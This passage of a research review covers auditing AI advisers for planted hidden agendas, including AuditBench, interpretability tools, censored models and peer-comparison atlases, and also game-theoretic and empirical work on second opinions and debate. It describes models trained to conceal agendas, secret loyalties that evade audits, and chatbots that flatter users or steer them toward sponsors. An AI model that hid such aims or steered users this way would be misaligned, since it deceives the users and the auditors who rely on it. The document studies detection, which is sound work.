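Even these rates overstate how well an auditor would do in practice, because the auditor knew that every model had something to find and was not penalized for nine wrong guesses. A real auditor has to decide whether to accuse a company at all. If 50 of 1,000 advisers had a planted agenda, and an audit caught 58% of them but wrongly accused 10% of the 950 honest ones, it would make 29 correct accusations and 95 false ones.

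### What inside access adds

Access to a model's internals did not reliably help in AuditBench. On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, five tools that read or altered internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger concealment, they lowered it by almost four points. Pushing a model towards honesty did particularly badly because the model often reported faults it didn't have, which wasted the auditor's time.

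Internal tools helped the auditor detect the bias of the model that opposed AI regulation. With plain chat, the auditor succeeded in one of 16 attempts. When it could see which concepts were active inside the model, it noticed several about regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight. A tool that describes internal activity in words raised the number to 14, but two of the tools that needed only control of the input format each raised it to 15.

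Newer internal tools do better than earlier ones, but not always better than text-based methods. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved way of steering models towards honesty found 83–91% of behaviours in the models trained on documents. Having those models continue raw text had already found about the same share.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own habits. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model and trained the add-on to make each copy report its behaviour correctly. An auditor can then attach it to other versions of that model. It scored 59% on AuditBench, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected an error in some of their models and reran their tests.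 They now report 58.0% for their best tool, so the add-on's lead may be smaller than it looks.

The add-on reported underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about the deliberately underperforming models from 2025, but also in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that had no such behaviour. A gap like this could help an auditor decide where to look, but it is not enough to support an accusation.

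The clearest gain from internal access comes from the original game with the chocolate recipes. Anthropic trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words alone. A more accurate reconstruction means the description captured more of the activity. Without the training data, an auditor using this tool found the hidden aim 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% using other internal tools. Even with the tool, the auditor missed the aim in at least 85% of attempts.

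The descriptions can also be wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared true descriptions with fluent alternatives containing one to four false claims. The method favoured the true version only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It never confused a true description with one of some other activity, so the descriptions may be more reliable about a model's general concerns than about its particular motives. More training doesn't necessarily fix this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that it can eventually make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

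Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried a different approach, which requires permission to retrain the model. They trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small part of each model to change. A model that already had the behaviour learned from the examples more easily than one that didn't. This difference distinguished seven AuditBench models from an ordinary one, even though the examples only resembled the planted behaviours.

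The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. When training could change only 5% of the adjustable values, false claims reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. For two behaviours the model wasn't known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. But the auditor has to guess the behaviour first, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

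### Knowledge that censored models withhold

Auditors can test their techniques on a real political agenda in Chinese models, which their developers train to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used 90 questions on such subjects to test which techniques would bring it out.

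The researchers took more than 1,500 facts from an OpenAI model's answers, used a Google model to verify them, and counted how many appeared in the Chinese models' answers. The smaller of their two main test models, a version of Qwen3, produced 26% of the facts over ten attempts at each question. After they trained it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it produced 73%. The training contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the extra facts must already have been stored in the model.

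Two techniques that need no access to the model's internals also worked well. One has the model continue a raw text in which an "unbiased AI" answers the question. The other puts 16 truthful answers on other subjects before the question. Both made three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, considerably more truthful, though no technique removed every falsehood.

These results only partly match AuditBench's. Prompting with raw text worked in both studies, but having the model write the user's message, one of AuditBench's best tools, made the Qwen models less honest than plain questioning did. An auditor who chose tools by their AuditBench scores could therefore have chosen a poor one for the Qwen models. Casademunt and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be poor substitutes for natural ones because they can be unusually easy to locate inside a model.

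This was also an easier task than finding an unknown agenda. The researchers knew which subjects the models censor, chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, and had a list of facts to check against. An auditor who suspects an adviser of favouring a sponsor has no such list, because there may be no single correct recommendation.

The researchers also showed a censored model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. The model judged them almost as well as an uncensored OpenAI model did. Ordinary auditors could use this method to pick out answers for a person to check, but it would not expose an adviser that steers people with true but selective facts.

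### Comparing a model with its peers

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, look for agendas in a model by comparing its internal activity with that of other models. They first take a panel of four models and identify their features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with particular topics or phrases. They then try to reconstruct a fifth model's activity from the panel's features. The activity they can't reconstruct may be peculiar to the fifth model, so they search that activity for features the panel lacks.

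To test the method, the researchers trained models from the Mistral and Qwen families to promote a fictional dessert brand, an obsolete theory of astronomy or a parody religion. In all six test runs, the top-ranked feature in the leftover activity corresponded to the planted aim. Two existing methods, tested only on Mistral, ranked it ninth and twelfth. Suppressing the top-ranked features stopped the promotion completely, which is good evidence that those features caused it.

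But these tests weren't blind, because Wu and Che ranked the features by comparing conversations in which the model promoted its aim with conversations in which it didn't. An auditor who already had both sets could probably have spotted a dessert brand by reading them.

They then audited an unmodified Qwen 2.5 on politics, using a panel of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo models. The leftover activity contained features linked to emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. On selected prompts, Qwen had refused every political question in one set and framed every social issue in another in terms of law and order. Suppressing the features cut refusals to 64% and the framing to 42%, while answers about maths, code, recipes and weather hardly changed.

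The audit does more to explain this slant than to detect it, since a slant in every answer is easy to see from outside. It also doesn't establish that anyone planted the slant. All four panel models had Western training, and Wu and Che point out that the features might not have stood out against a panel with closer relatives of Qwen. A bias that every panel model shares would not stand out either, so if all the leading chatbots leaned towards the same party, this method would miss it.

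### From planted agendas to real steering

Commercial or political steering is likely to be harder to find than most of these planted behaviours. In AuditBench, plain chat reliably exposed flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding because they appeared in ordinary replies. An adviser that only slightly favoured a sponsor's counselling app would give no such sign. Narrower agendas are harder still to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that narrowly planted loyalties mostly escaped black-box audits, although checks of the training data could identify suspicious examples.

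Planted behaviours also leave traces that a real agenda might not. Researchers usually add them to a finished model through brief extra training, which changes a small and recognisable part of it. A company could instead build in a preference gradually, leaving no clean version for comparison. Shenoy and colleagues tested something similar by planting two behaviours in the model before developing their add-on from it. The add-on reported the behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when they planted them afterwards.

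Even a perfect examination of the model's internals would not reveal steering that comes from the company's instructions to the chatbot or from web pages that campaigns write for it to find. To detect such steering, auditors would need to see the instructions, the search results and the company's advertising arrangements.

Tests on planted agendas therefore support giving auditors inside access, mainly because it helps them form suspicions to check. An internal tool might suggest that an adviser treats one brand or party differently. The auditor could then ask the public app a few hundred matched questions to see whether the difference appears in the answers users get. Training records could help show whether someone intended it.

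Before relying on a clean result, the auditor should find out how often its procedure catches mild steering. The company could let a third party train a slight preference for a sponsor into some copies of the adviser, and the auditor could examine these alongside unaltered copies without knowing which were which. If the auditor missed most of the altered copies, its failure to find such a preference in the real adviser would be very weak evidence that none existed.

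## When should a second adviser help in theory?

If an audit misses a slight preference for a sponsor, users have to protect themselves, most obviously by asking another adviser. Long before chatbots existed, economists modeled this problem as a client consulting experts who know more than she does but want a slightly different outcome. An AI adviser "wants" an outcome only in the sense that its maker built it to bring that outcome about. The models show whether a second adviser with its own agenda makes the first more truthful. When both advisers are honest but sometimes wrong, the value of a second one depends instead on how often they make the same mistakes.

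### One adviser with a small bias

Suppose someone asks an AI adviser what share of her savings to put into a risky fund. The right share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the adviser knows it. Her loss is the square of the gap between the share she invests and the right share. The adviser earns its maker a commission, so it aims for 0.05 more than the right share, and its loss is the square of the gap between the share she invests and that target. She knows about the bias.

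She can't simply subtract 0.05 from the figure she hears. If she did, the adviser could hit its target by naming a figure 0.10 too high, and if she subtracted 0.10, it could add 0.15. No exact figure is believable, but a rough range can be. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, start from a 1982 result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. If an adviser with bias *b* can credibly distinguish *N* ranges, the *n*th cut between them is at

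aₙ = n/N − 2n(N − n)b

With a bias of 1/20 and three ranges, the cuts are at 1/3 − 1/5 = 2/15 and 2/3 − 1/5 = 7/15. The adviser reveals only whether the right share is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. The client then invests the midpoint of that range, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

The adviser has no reason to misstate the range. If the right share is 7/15, its target is 0.517, halfway between 0.30 and 0.73, so it does equally well with either. It prefers 0.30 when the right share is lower and 0.73 when it is higher. It can't credibly distinguish four ranges, because the first cutoff between them would fall below zero.

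The advice still helps the client, reducing her average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. But the adviser's small bias removes most of the detail, especially at the top of the scale, where an adviser that always wants her to invest more is hardest to believe.

### A second adviser with an agenda

Krishna and Morgan then add a second adviser. They assume that both advisers know the right answer exactly and that everyone knows both advisers' biases. Each adviser speaks once, and the second hears the first before speaking. Neither can prove what they say, and the client draws the correct conclusions from what she hears. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and the results are for the most informative one. There is always also a useless equilibrium, in which the client ignores both advisers.

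A second adviser biased in the same direction as the first never helps. If the first exaggerates a little, the second has no reason to contradict it, so adding the second doesn't deter the exaggeration. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the advisers have biases of 1/40 and 1/9. The client's average squared error is 0.0083 when consulting only the less biased adviser, but about three times as high, 0.0247, in the best equilibrium where both advisers' messages matter.

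A second adviser helps if its bias is opposite to the first's. Suppose the first adviser wants the client to invest less than is right for her, and the second wants her to invest 0.05 more. She consults them in that order and follows the first adviser's figure unless the second names one at least 0.10 higher, in which case she follows the second. Say the right share to invest is 0.60. If the first adviser says so, the second gains nothing by objecting, because it would have to name at least 0.70, which is as far above its target of 0.65 as 0.60 is below it. If the first adviser says 0.57 instead, the second does better by objecting with 0.67. The client then invests 0.67 rather than 0.60, so the first adviser, which wants her to invest less, does better by telling the truth.

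This arrangement fails only when the right share is above 0.90, because an objection would then require a figure above 1. Below that point, the client learns the exact share. Her average squared error falls to 0.00008, about 190 times lower than with one adviser. The second adviser knows nothing that the first doesn't, so it helps only because it can contradict the first.

Extreme biases weaken this result. In the savings example, an adviser is an extremist if its bias is at least 1/2 in either direction, which means it would always prefer the client to invest everything (or nothing) rather than the right share. Krishna and Morgan prove that two opposing extremists convey no information. If only one adviser is an extremist, the order in which they speak can matter. With biases of −1/2 and +1/3, the client learns something only if the extremist speaks first.

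The abstract of the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), states that consulting two advisers with opposite biases is "always beneficial" but does not mention extremists. The 1999 abstract also uses "always", but adds that a cabinet of extremists is worthless. That exception is a theorem about the same kind of one-round consultation, so "always" is too strong without it. The published version adds that a longer debate between advisers with opposite biases, in which they can rebut each other, can reveal the whole truth.

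That result seems to support AI debate, but the extremist result counts against it. A debater told to win for its assigned side, whatever the truth, is an extremist in Krishna and Morgan's sense. Two such debaters could still inform a judge, but only through evidence outside their model, such as quotations or calculations the judge can check.

The model also differs from the simplest second opinion, in which someone puts the same question to two chatbots in separate windows and neither sees the other's answer. Krishna and Morgan note that advisers who speak simultaneously could reveal everything, even if both want her to invest more. She would follow the lower of their figures, so neither could gain by raising its own. But this equilibrium no longer holds if the advisers' knowledge is even slightly inexact, as a chatbot's always is.

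### Competition between companies

Krishna and Morgan's advisers can say anything once they know the facts, whereas a chatbot company fixes much of its adviser's behaviour when it releases a model. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study advisers that commit in advance to a way of conversing. The user knows how each adviser will behave and chooses her responses accordingly. They mainly ask whether competition between biased advisers can serve her as well as a perfectly loyal adviser would.

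Their answer depends on a condition about what the advisers want. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U*₁ to *U*ₖ be the payoffs of the *k* advisers. There must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every set of facts

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Some weighted average of the advisers' goals has to match the user's goals to within ε, after adding a constant. The set of all weighted averages of the advisers' goals is called their convex hull. No adviser needs to share the user's goals, as long as the advisers' biases can cancel out.

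Suppose a voter gets 5 points for choosing the candidate who suits her better and 2 for choosing the other. Her two advisers each get the same points she does, but one gets 4 extra if she chooses the Democrat and the other gets 4 extra if she chooses the Republican.

| Better candidate for her | Her choice | Voter | Adviser leaning Democratic | Adviser leaning Republican | Advisers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
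| Democrat | Democrat | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Democrat | Republican | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Republican | Democrat | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Republican | Republican | 5 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

Each adviser always prefers its own party's candidate, but the two advisers' average payoff is always 2 points above the voter's, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

Collina and colleagues prove three main results, for users who behave in different ways:

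- A user who consults every adviser and makes the best use of what she learns ends up at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly loyal adviser. This holds if a loyal adviser could have led her to the best choice.
- A less rational user reports her beliefs honestly and picks better options more often, but not always. She also gets close to the best possible result if her information largely overlaps with the advisers'. Her shortfall is 2ε plus further terms for imperfect communication and imperfect choice.
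- A user who tries out all the advisers and then relies on the best one ends up at most 2ε worse off than with a loyal adviser, without any assumption about who knows what.

The 2ε arises because, in equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching to behave as a loyal one would. The weighted average of their payoffs therefore doesn't rise either. That average stays within ε of the user's payoff, so a loyal adviser couldn't have improved her result by more than 2ε.

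In the voting example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the Democrat suits the voter better. If both advisers told her to choose the Democrat every time, she and the Republican-leaning adviser would each average 3.8 points. That adviser could raise its average to 6.6 by telling her the truth. It therefore wouldn't keep recommending the Democrat every time, and in every equilibrium the voter gets her full 5 points.

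Suppose both advisers lean Democratic. Every weighted average of their goals then favours the Democrat by 4 points. The best constant spreads this error evenly between the two candidates, so ε is 2. The theorem guarantees the voter only 5 − 4 = 1 point, less than she would get from the wrong candidate. The advice can also actually fail. If both advisers always recommend the Democrat, each averages 7.8 points, compared with 7.4 from telling the truth. Neither has a reason to change, and the voter does no better than if she had asked nobody.

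Today's chatbots can resemble either pair, depending on the question. GPT and Grok favoured opposite parties in Convovo's forced choices, but both gave mostly left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's test.

Opposite biases are also not enough if the advisers ignore each other. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, each of whom plans as if the other did not exist. The defendant is guilty with probability two-thirds. The judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to win an acquittal whenever the defendant is innocent and half the time when he is guilty. The judge averages 5/3 points, the same as she would get by convicting everyone without listening. If both lawyers had planned for the other's presence,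 she would have averaged 2.

### How realistic the conditions are

Collina and colleagues tested whether the convex-hull condition is plausible. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini played an ordinary person, whom the researchers treated as the user, and scored 1,000 ethical scenarios. They then made 100 imperfect advisers by rewording the instructions. The best weighted average of the advisers had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. A similar experiment with films used real people's average ratings as the user's goals, and the reduction was about 71%. The researchers also compared survey answers from individual Americans with those of nine language models. Again, a weighted combination of the models matched people better than any single model.

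These results make it more plausible that diverse advisers can surround a user's goals, but they don't show that the condition holds. The theorems limit the largest error over every action and set of facts, while the experiments measured average error. Advisers made by rewording one model's instructions also have different faults from advisers supplied by companies with commercial or political interests. The plain average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser, so a user can't get the same benefit by averaging the answers she receives. The theorems require the advisers to compete, but the user doesn't need to know the right weights.

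The researchers also simulated markets of up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and adding a second adviser usually helped her considerably. These results confirm the mathematics for advisers that follow the model's rules, but they don't show whether companies follow those rules.

The assumptions about users are also strong. In the first result, the user knows how every adviser behaves and draws the correct conclusion from everything it tells her. The result for less rational users relies on long conversations. For a choice between two options, the formula gives about 60 trillion rounds to bring one of its error terms down to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with a 10% chance of failure. Real conversations may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

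The result for a user who picks one adviser is the most practical, but it requires her to know how well each adviser would serve her across many questions. Published audits could give her some of that information, so in theory, audits and competition should work better together than separately.

### Advisers that try to please

Political leanings can differ between companies, but all of them may try to please users. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), models an AI that knows more than the user about some relevant fact. The AI's objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what she would like to believe.

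A sophisticated user expects the tilt and discounts its predictable part. She still learns less than she would from a neutral adviser, because the AI's answers also depend less on the facts. A user who underestimates the tilt mistakes it for information, so her political preferences distort her factual beliefs. Across many users, this produces polarisation.

In the model, better-informed users get more informative and less tilted advice. The distortion does the most damage when a user's preferences and beliefs diverge, for example when she hopes a governor's energy plan will work but suspects it won't. If she already believes it will, flattery can change her view less. Greater sophistication helps users interpret the advice, but it can also make the AI's messages less informative.

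The model also suggests a test for auditors, who can't change the facts but can vary a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs. Egorov and Sonin show that varying these independently can reveal how strongly the AI's answers respond to the facts. For example, one invented voter could hope that the energy plan works and expect it to, while another could hope it works but doubt that it will. Most of the audits described earlier vary only the user's politics, which mixes preferences with beliefs.

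Egorov and Sonin model a single AI, but their result, combined with Krishna and Morgan's, also applies to second opinions. If the hopeful voter asks three chatbots that all try to please her, all three will lean towards saying that the plan will succeed. For her, they resemble experts biased in the same direction, even if their makers have opposite politics. In Collina and colleagues' terms, every weighted average of the chatbots' goals has the same bias, so competition between them can't remove it. Their agreement may even make her more confident in a mistaken belief.

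This is an inference about chatbots, not a theorem. Krishna and Morgan assume fixed biases that everyone knows, whereas a tilt towards the user depends on what the adviser can infer about her. She could therefore ask without revealing what she hopes for, or tell one of the chatbots that she hopes for the opposite, so that the two tilt in different directions. She could also choose a second adviser whose advice, according to an audit, doesn't shift with the user's opinion.

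### When both advisers are honest

Advisers with no agenda still make mistakes. Suppose each adviser is wrong on a fraction *p* of questions, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. A correlation of 0 means that one adviser's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always err together. If the first is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong too is

p + ρ(1 − p)

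If each adviser is wrong 20% of the time, this gives the second column of the table. The other columns follow from it. The last column assumes yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same.

| Error correlation | Second wrong when first is wrong | Both wrong | Advisers disagree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 32% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 12% | 16% | 14% |
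| 0.8 | 84% | 16.8% | 6.4% | 18% |

If the two advisers' errors are uncorrelated, agreement between them cuts the risk of a wrong answer from 20% to 6%. At a correlation of 0.8, agreement cuts the risk only to 18%, so a user who treated the second answer as confirmation would gain little. She would also rarely get a warning, because the advisers would disagree on only 6.4% of questions.

Adding advisers helps little when their errors are strongly correlated. When numerical estimates are averaged, *n* advisers whose errors have correlation *ρ* are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten advisers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of advisers is equivalent to more than two.

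### How similar the models' mistakes are

Recent measurements mostly put the correlation between leading models' errors at around 0.4 to 0.5. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 on two sets of questions for 15 frontier models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the errors of models judging which of two answers was better. The average correlation was 0.42 for leading models from different companies, about the same as between different versions of Gemini. At a correlation of 0.42, if each adviser was wrong 20% of the time, the second would be wrong in 54% of the cases where the first was.

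These averages understate how often every model fails at once. In the group of 15, all the models were wrong together on 3.3% of one set of questions and 3.0% of the other. A standard statistical model based on the average correlations predicted 0.11% and 0.5%. The gap remained when the researchers kept only one model from each company's family. Some questions apparently mislead nearly every model, so asking a third or fourth chatbot about them would add false reassurance.

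When two models are both wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 of the models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it measures how often their agreement would hide a mistake, not how likely the second model is to be wrong.

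*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% for Colombian law, a subject much closer to personal advice. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, so someone who followed the majority would have done worse than someone who relied on that model alone.

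Some studies report higher correlations, but not all of these can be used in the formula above. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. He measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). With this measure, an event that surprises everyone gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction, even if their forecasts are otherwise unrelated, so part of the 0.77 comes from the shared outcome. The same caution applies to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which found a correlation of 0.59 between small models' errors in rough numerical estimates. In that study, models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families.

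More accurate models seem to make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found this even among models with different developers and designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Both studies compared stronger models with weaker ones, so they don't prove that similarity rises with every new release. But new models are usually more accurate than old ones, and the correlations of around 0.4 in 2026 are no evidence that the problem has gone away.

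Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, after allowing for accuracy. A monitor chosen because it is as capable as the first adviser might therefore approve the errors it should catch.

One exception is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compared how far several models' responses deviated from the expected ones on 62 tasks. Most of the models had very similar patterns, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. With 62 tasks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36. Even the top of that range is lower than most other measurements, so some pairs of leading models may be much better second advisers for each other than the averages imply. All these studies used tasks with a reference answer,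 so they are weak evidence about whether advisers share a slant on how to vote or whether to leave a partner.

A weaker model could sometimes be the better second adviser. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading models and openly available ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Suppose the first adviser is wrong 20% of the time and an open model is wrong 35% of the time. When the first adviser is wrong, the open model would also be wrong in 42% of cases, compared with 54% for a second leading model. The open model would catch more mistakes, but it would also contradict 33% of the first adviser's correct answers, compared with 12% for the second leading model. On yes-or-no questions, the first adviser and the open model would disagree 38% of the time. The first adviser would be right in 70% of those disagreements, but the user would have to work out which ones.

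## Do people decide better with a second or opposing AI opinion?

Even a second adviser that catches many of the first one's mistakes helps only if the user can tell its good objections from its bad ones. Researchers have tested how well people do this with three designs: a parallel answer, which another AI gives without seeing the first reply; a critic, which attacks the first reply; and debate. A critic might tell a voter that the candidate her adviser recommended voted against a cut in energy taxes.

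A parallel adviser, a critic and a debate give the voter different information. If a parallel adviser disagrees with the first adviser, that is a sign that something may be wrong, because the second AI could have agreed. A critic told to object will object to good and bad advice alike, so the voter learns only from the quality of its objections. A debate also produces objections whether or not the advice is good, so she must again judge their quality, but she can see how well each one holds up against a reply.

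### Products that compare models

Companies already sell tools that compare answers from several AI models or have one model review another's work. In February 2026, the AI search company Perplexity launched Model Council, which sends a question to three models at once. A further model then merges their answers and highlights where they agree and conflict, according to Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity*. Microsoft uses the same name for a feature of Researcher, its tool for writing long reports. A GPT model and a Claude model each write a full report, and a summary shows where the two differ and what each adds. Researcher also has a mode called Critique, in which Claude reviews GPT's draft to improve its structure, completeness and sourcing, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. The user may never learn what Claude objected to, because the review happens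 before she receives the report.

The French Ministry of Culture runs a free public alternative, compar:IA, where people chat with two AIs without knowing which is which and then assess the answers. SKEMA's *Which AI is the most expert?* reports that the site's homepage advises visitors not to rely on just one AI. The government designed the site to collect data on which answers French speakers prefer (*compar:IA*, 2026). Those data can't show which answers served people better, and in the experiments on flattery, people often preferred the worse adviser.

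The companies' evidence has a similar gap because it concerns the quality of the output, not the decisions people make after reading it. Perplexity justifies its feature with internal data showing that models' performance varies by task, according to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026). TestingCatalog reports that Microsoft's system scored 13.88% higher than a Perplexity system on a benchmark of research quality. There seems to be no independent test of whether any of these products improves decisions.

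People who consult more than one model will often see the models disagree, so it matters how they respond to disagreement. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared pairs of models that each scored above 60% on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. The models in a pair gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions, depending on the pair and the test.

### Two answers side by side

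In an early experiment, Lu, Wang and Yin (*Does More Advice Help?*, 2024) asked 428 online workers to decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answers, 15 of which were right. Three of the four groups also saw another person's answers. The researchers chose these other people so that they agreed with the AI about 77% of the time in one group, 51% in another and 30% in the third.

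Seeing a second opinion made participants follow the AI less. They accepted fewer of its wrong answers (over-reliance) but rejected more of its right ones (under-reliance), and the share of correct decisions (appropriate reliance) did not change significantly. Participants also took longer and felt more confident when they were right.

The two effects cancelled out partly because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a one-point rise in under-reliance offset a three-point fall in over-reliance. Some of the second opinions were also poor. Someone who agreed with the AI on only six of the 20 reviews disagreed with it on 14. Since the AI got only five wrong, at least nine of those disagreements were mistakes, and that person could have been right about 11 reviews at most.

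In a second experiment with 516 people, the results were similar whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. A third experiment, with 336 people, let some participants decide when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once showed less over-reliance on the AI and no more under-reliance, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This result is promising but less certain, because people who ask for a second opinion may be more careful to begin with.

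The task was also very unlike a personal decision. The 20 reviews came to nearly 6,000 words, but the median participant in the first experiment finished in 176 seconds. Most participants can't have read the reviews properly, so they probably relied on the advice more than someone deciding whether to leave a partner would.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a related experiment that split one AI's advice into separate recommendations based on different kinds of input. With the overall advice alone, participants decided correctly 61.8% of the time. Adding the separate recommendations raised this to 63.1%, and also adding explanations raised it to 66.9%. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by always following it. Across all conditions, they rejected 39% of its wrong recommendations and 28% of its right ones. The extra detail changed how often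 they followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) found that having more AI advisers helped in some tests. In the main study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions of one type: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. They gave their own answer first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right exactly 70% of the time.

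When participants had three AI advisers instead of one, their average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and their median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. There was no clear difference on the reoffending task. Participants did not do significantly better with five advisers than with one on any task. Even with three advisers, the typical participant in the dating task did slightly worse than they would have by copying any one of them.

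The danger came from unanimous advice. The table shows how often people who saw advice from three AIs corrected their own wrong answer when most of the AIs were right, and how often they kept their right answer when most were wrong.

| Task | Corrected a mistake: AIs unanimous | Corrected a mistake: AIs split | Kept a right answer: AIs unanimous | Kept a right answer: AIs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
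| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to stand by a correct answer, but less likely to correct a wrong one. With five AIs, a four-to-one split still improved accuracy, but a three-to-two split did not. One participant wrote that they felt obliged to go along once most of the AIs agreed.

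The advisers in this study were simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o, and participants could not ask them questions. People might respond differently to chatbots they know. Leading chatbots often make the same errors, so a user who treats their agreement as proof will sometimes give up a correct answer.

### One AI that objects

There is less evidence on AI critics, and much of it concerns groups. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), an earlier experiment found that an AI devil's advocate could, under the right conditions, improve teams' predictions of risk by making them examine the information more carefully. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior members of a group described such a critic's effect on decisions as subtle. One felt less alone in disagreeing with the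 others. Another thought the AI wasn't worth the extra mental effort if the outcome would be the same.

The most useful figures on individuals come from a debate experiment reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. They then spent three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o debating each other or one copy arguing for a single answer (consultancy). The AIs could cite reference sources and take questions from the judges. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

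The single adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer, so in about half of its sessions it opposed the judge's first answer and in effect acted as a critic. In those sessions, it changed the judge's mind 75% of the time when the judge had been wrong and 51% of the time when the judge had been right. Because more judges started out right than wrong, its objections misled judges in 71 sessions and corrected them in 62.

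A critic that always objects can therefore worsen the decisions of someone who is usually right. But the judges in these sessions heard only the objections, whereas in a debate another AI defends the challenged answer.

### Two AIs that argue with each other

Judges became more accurate after watching a debate, whichever beliefs they had started with:

| Judges | Single adviser: before | Single adviser: after | Debate: before | Debate: after |
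|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |

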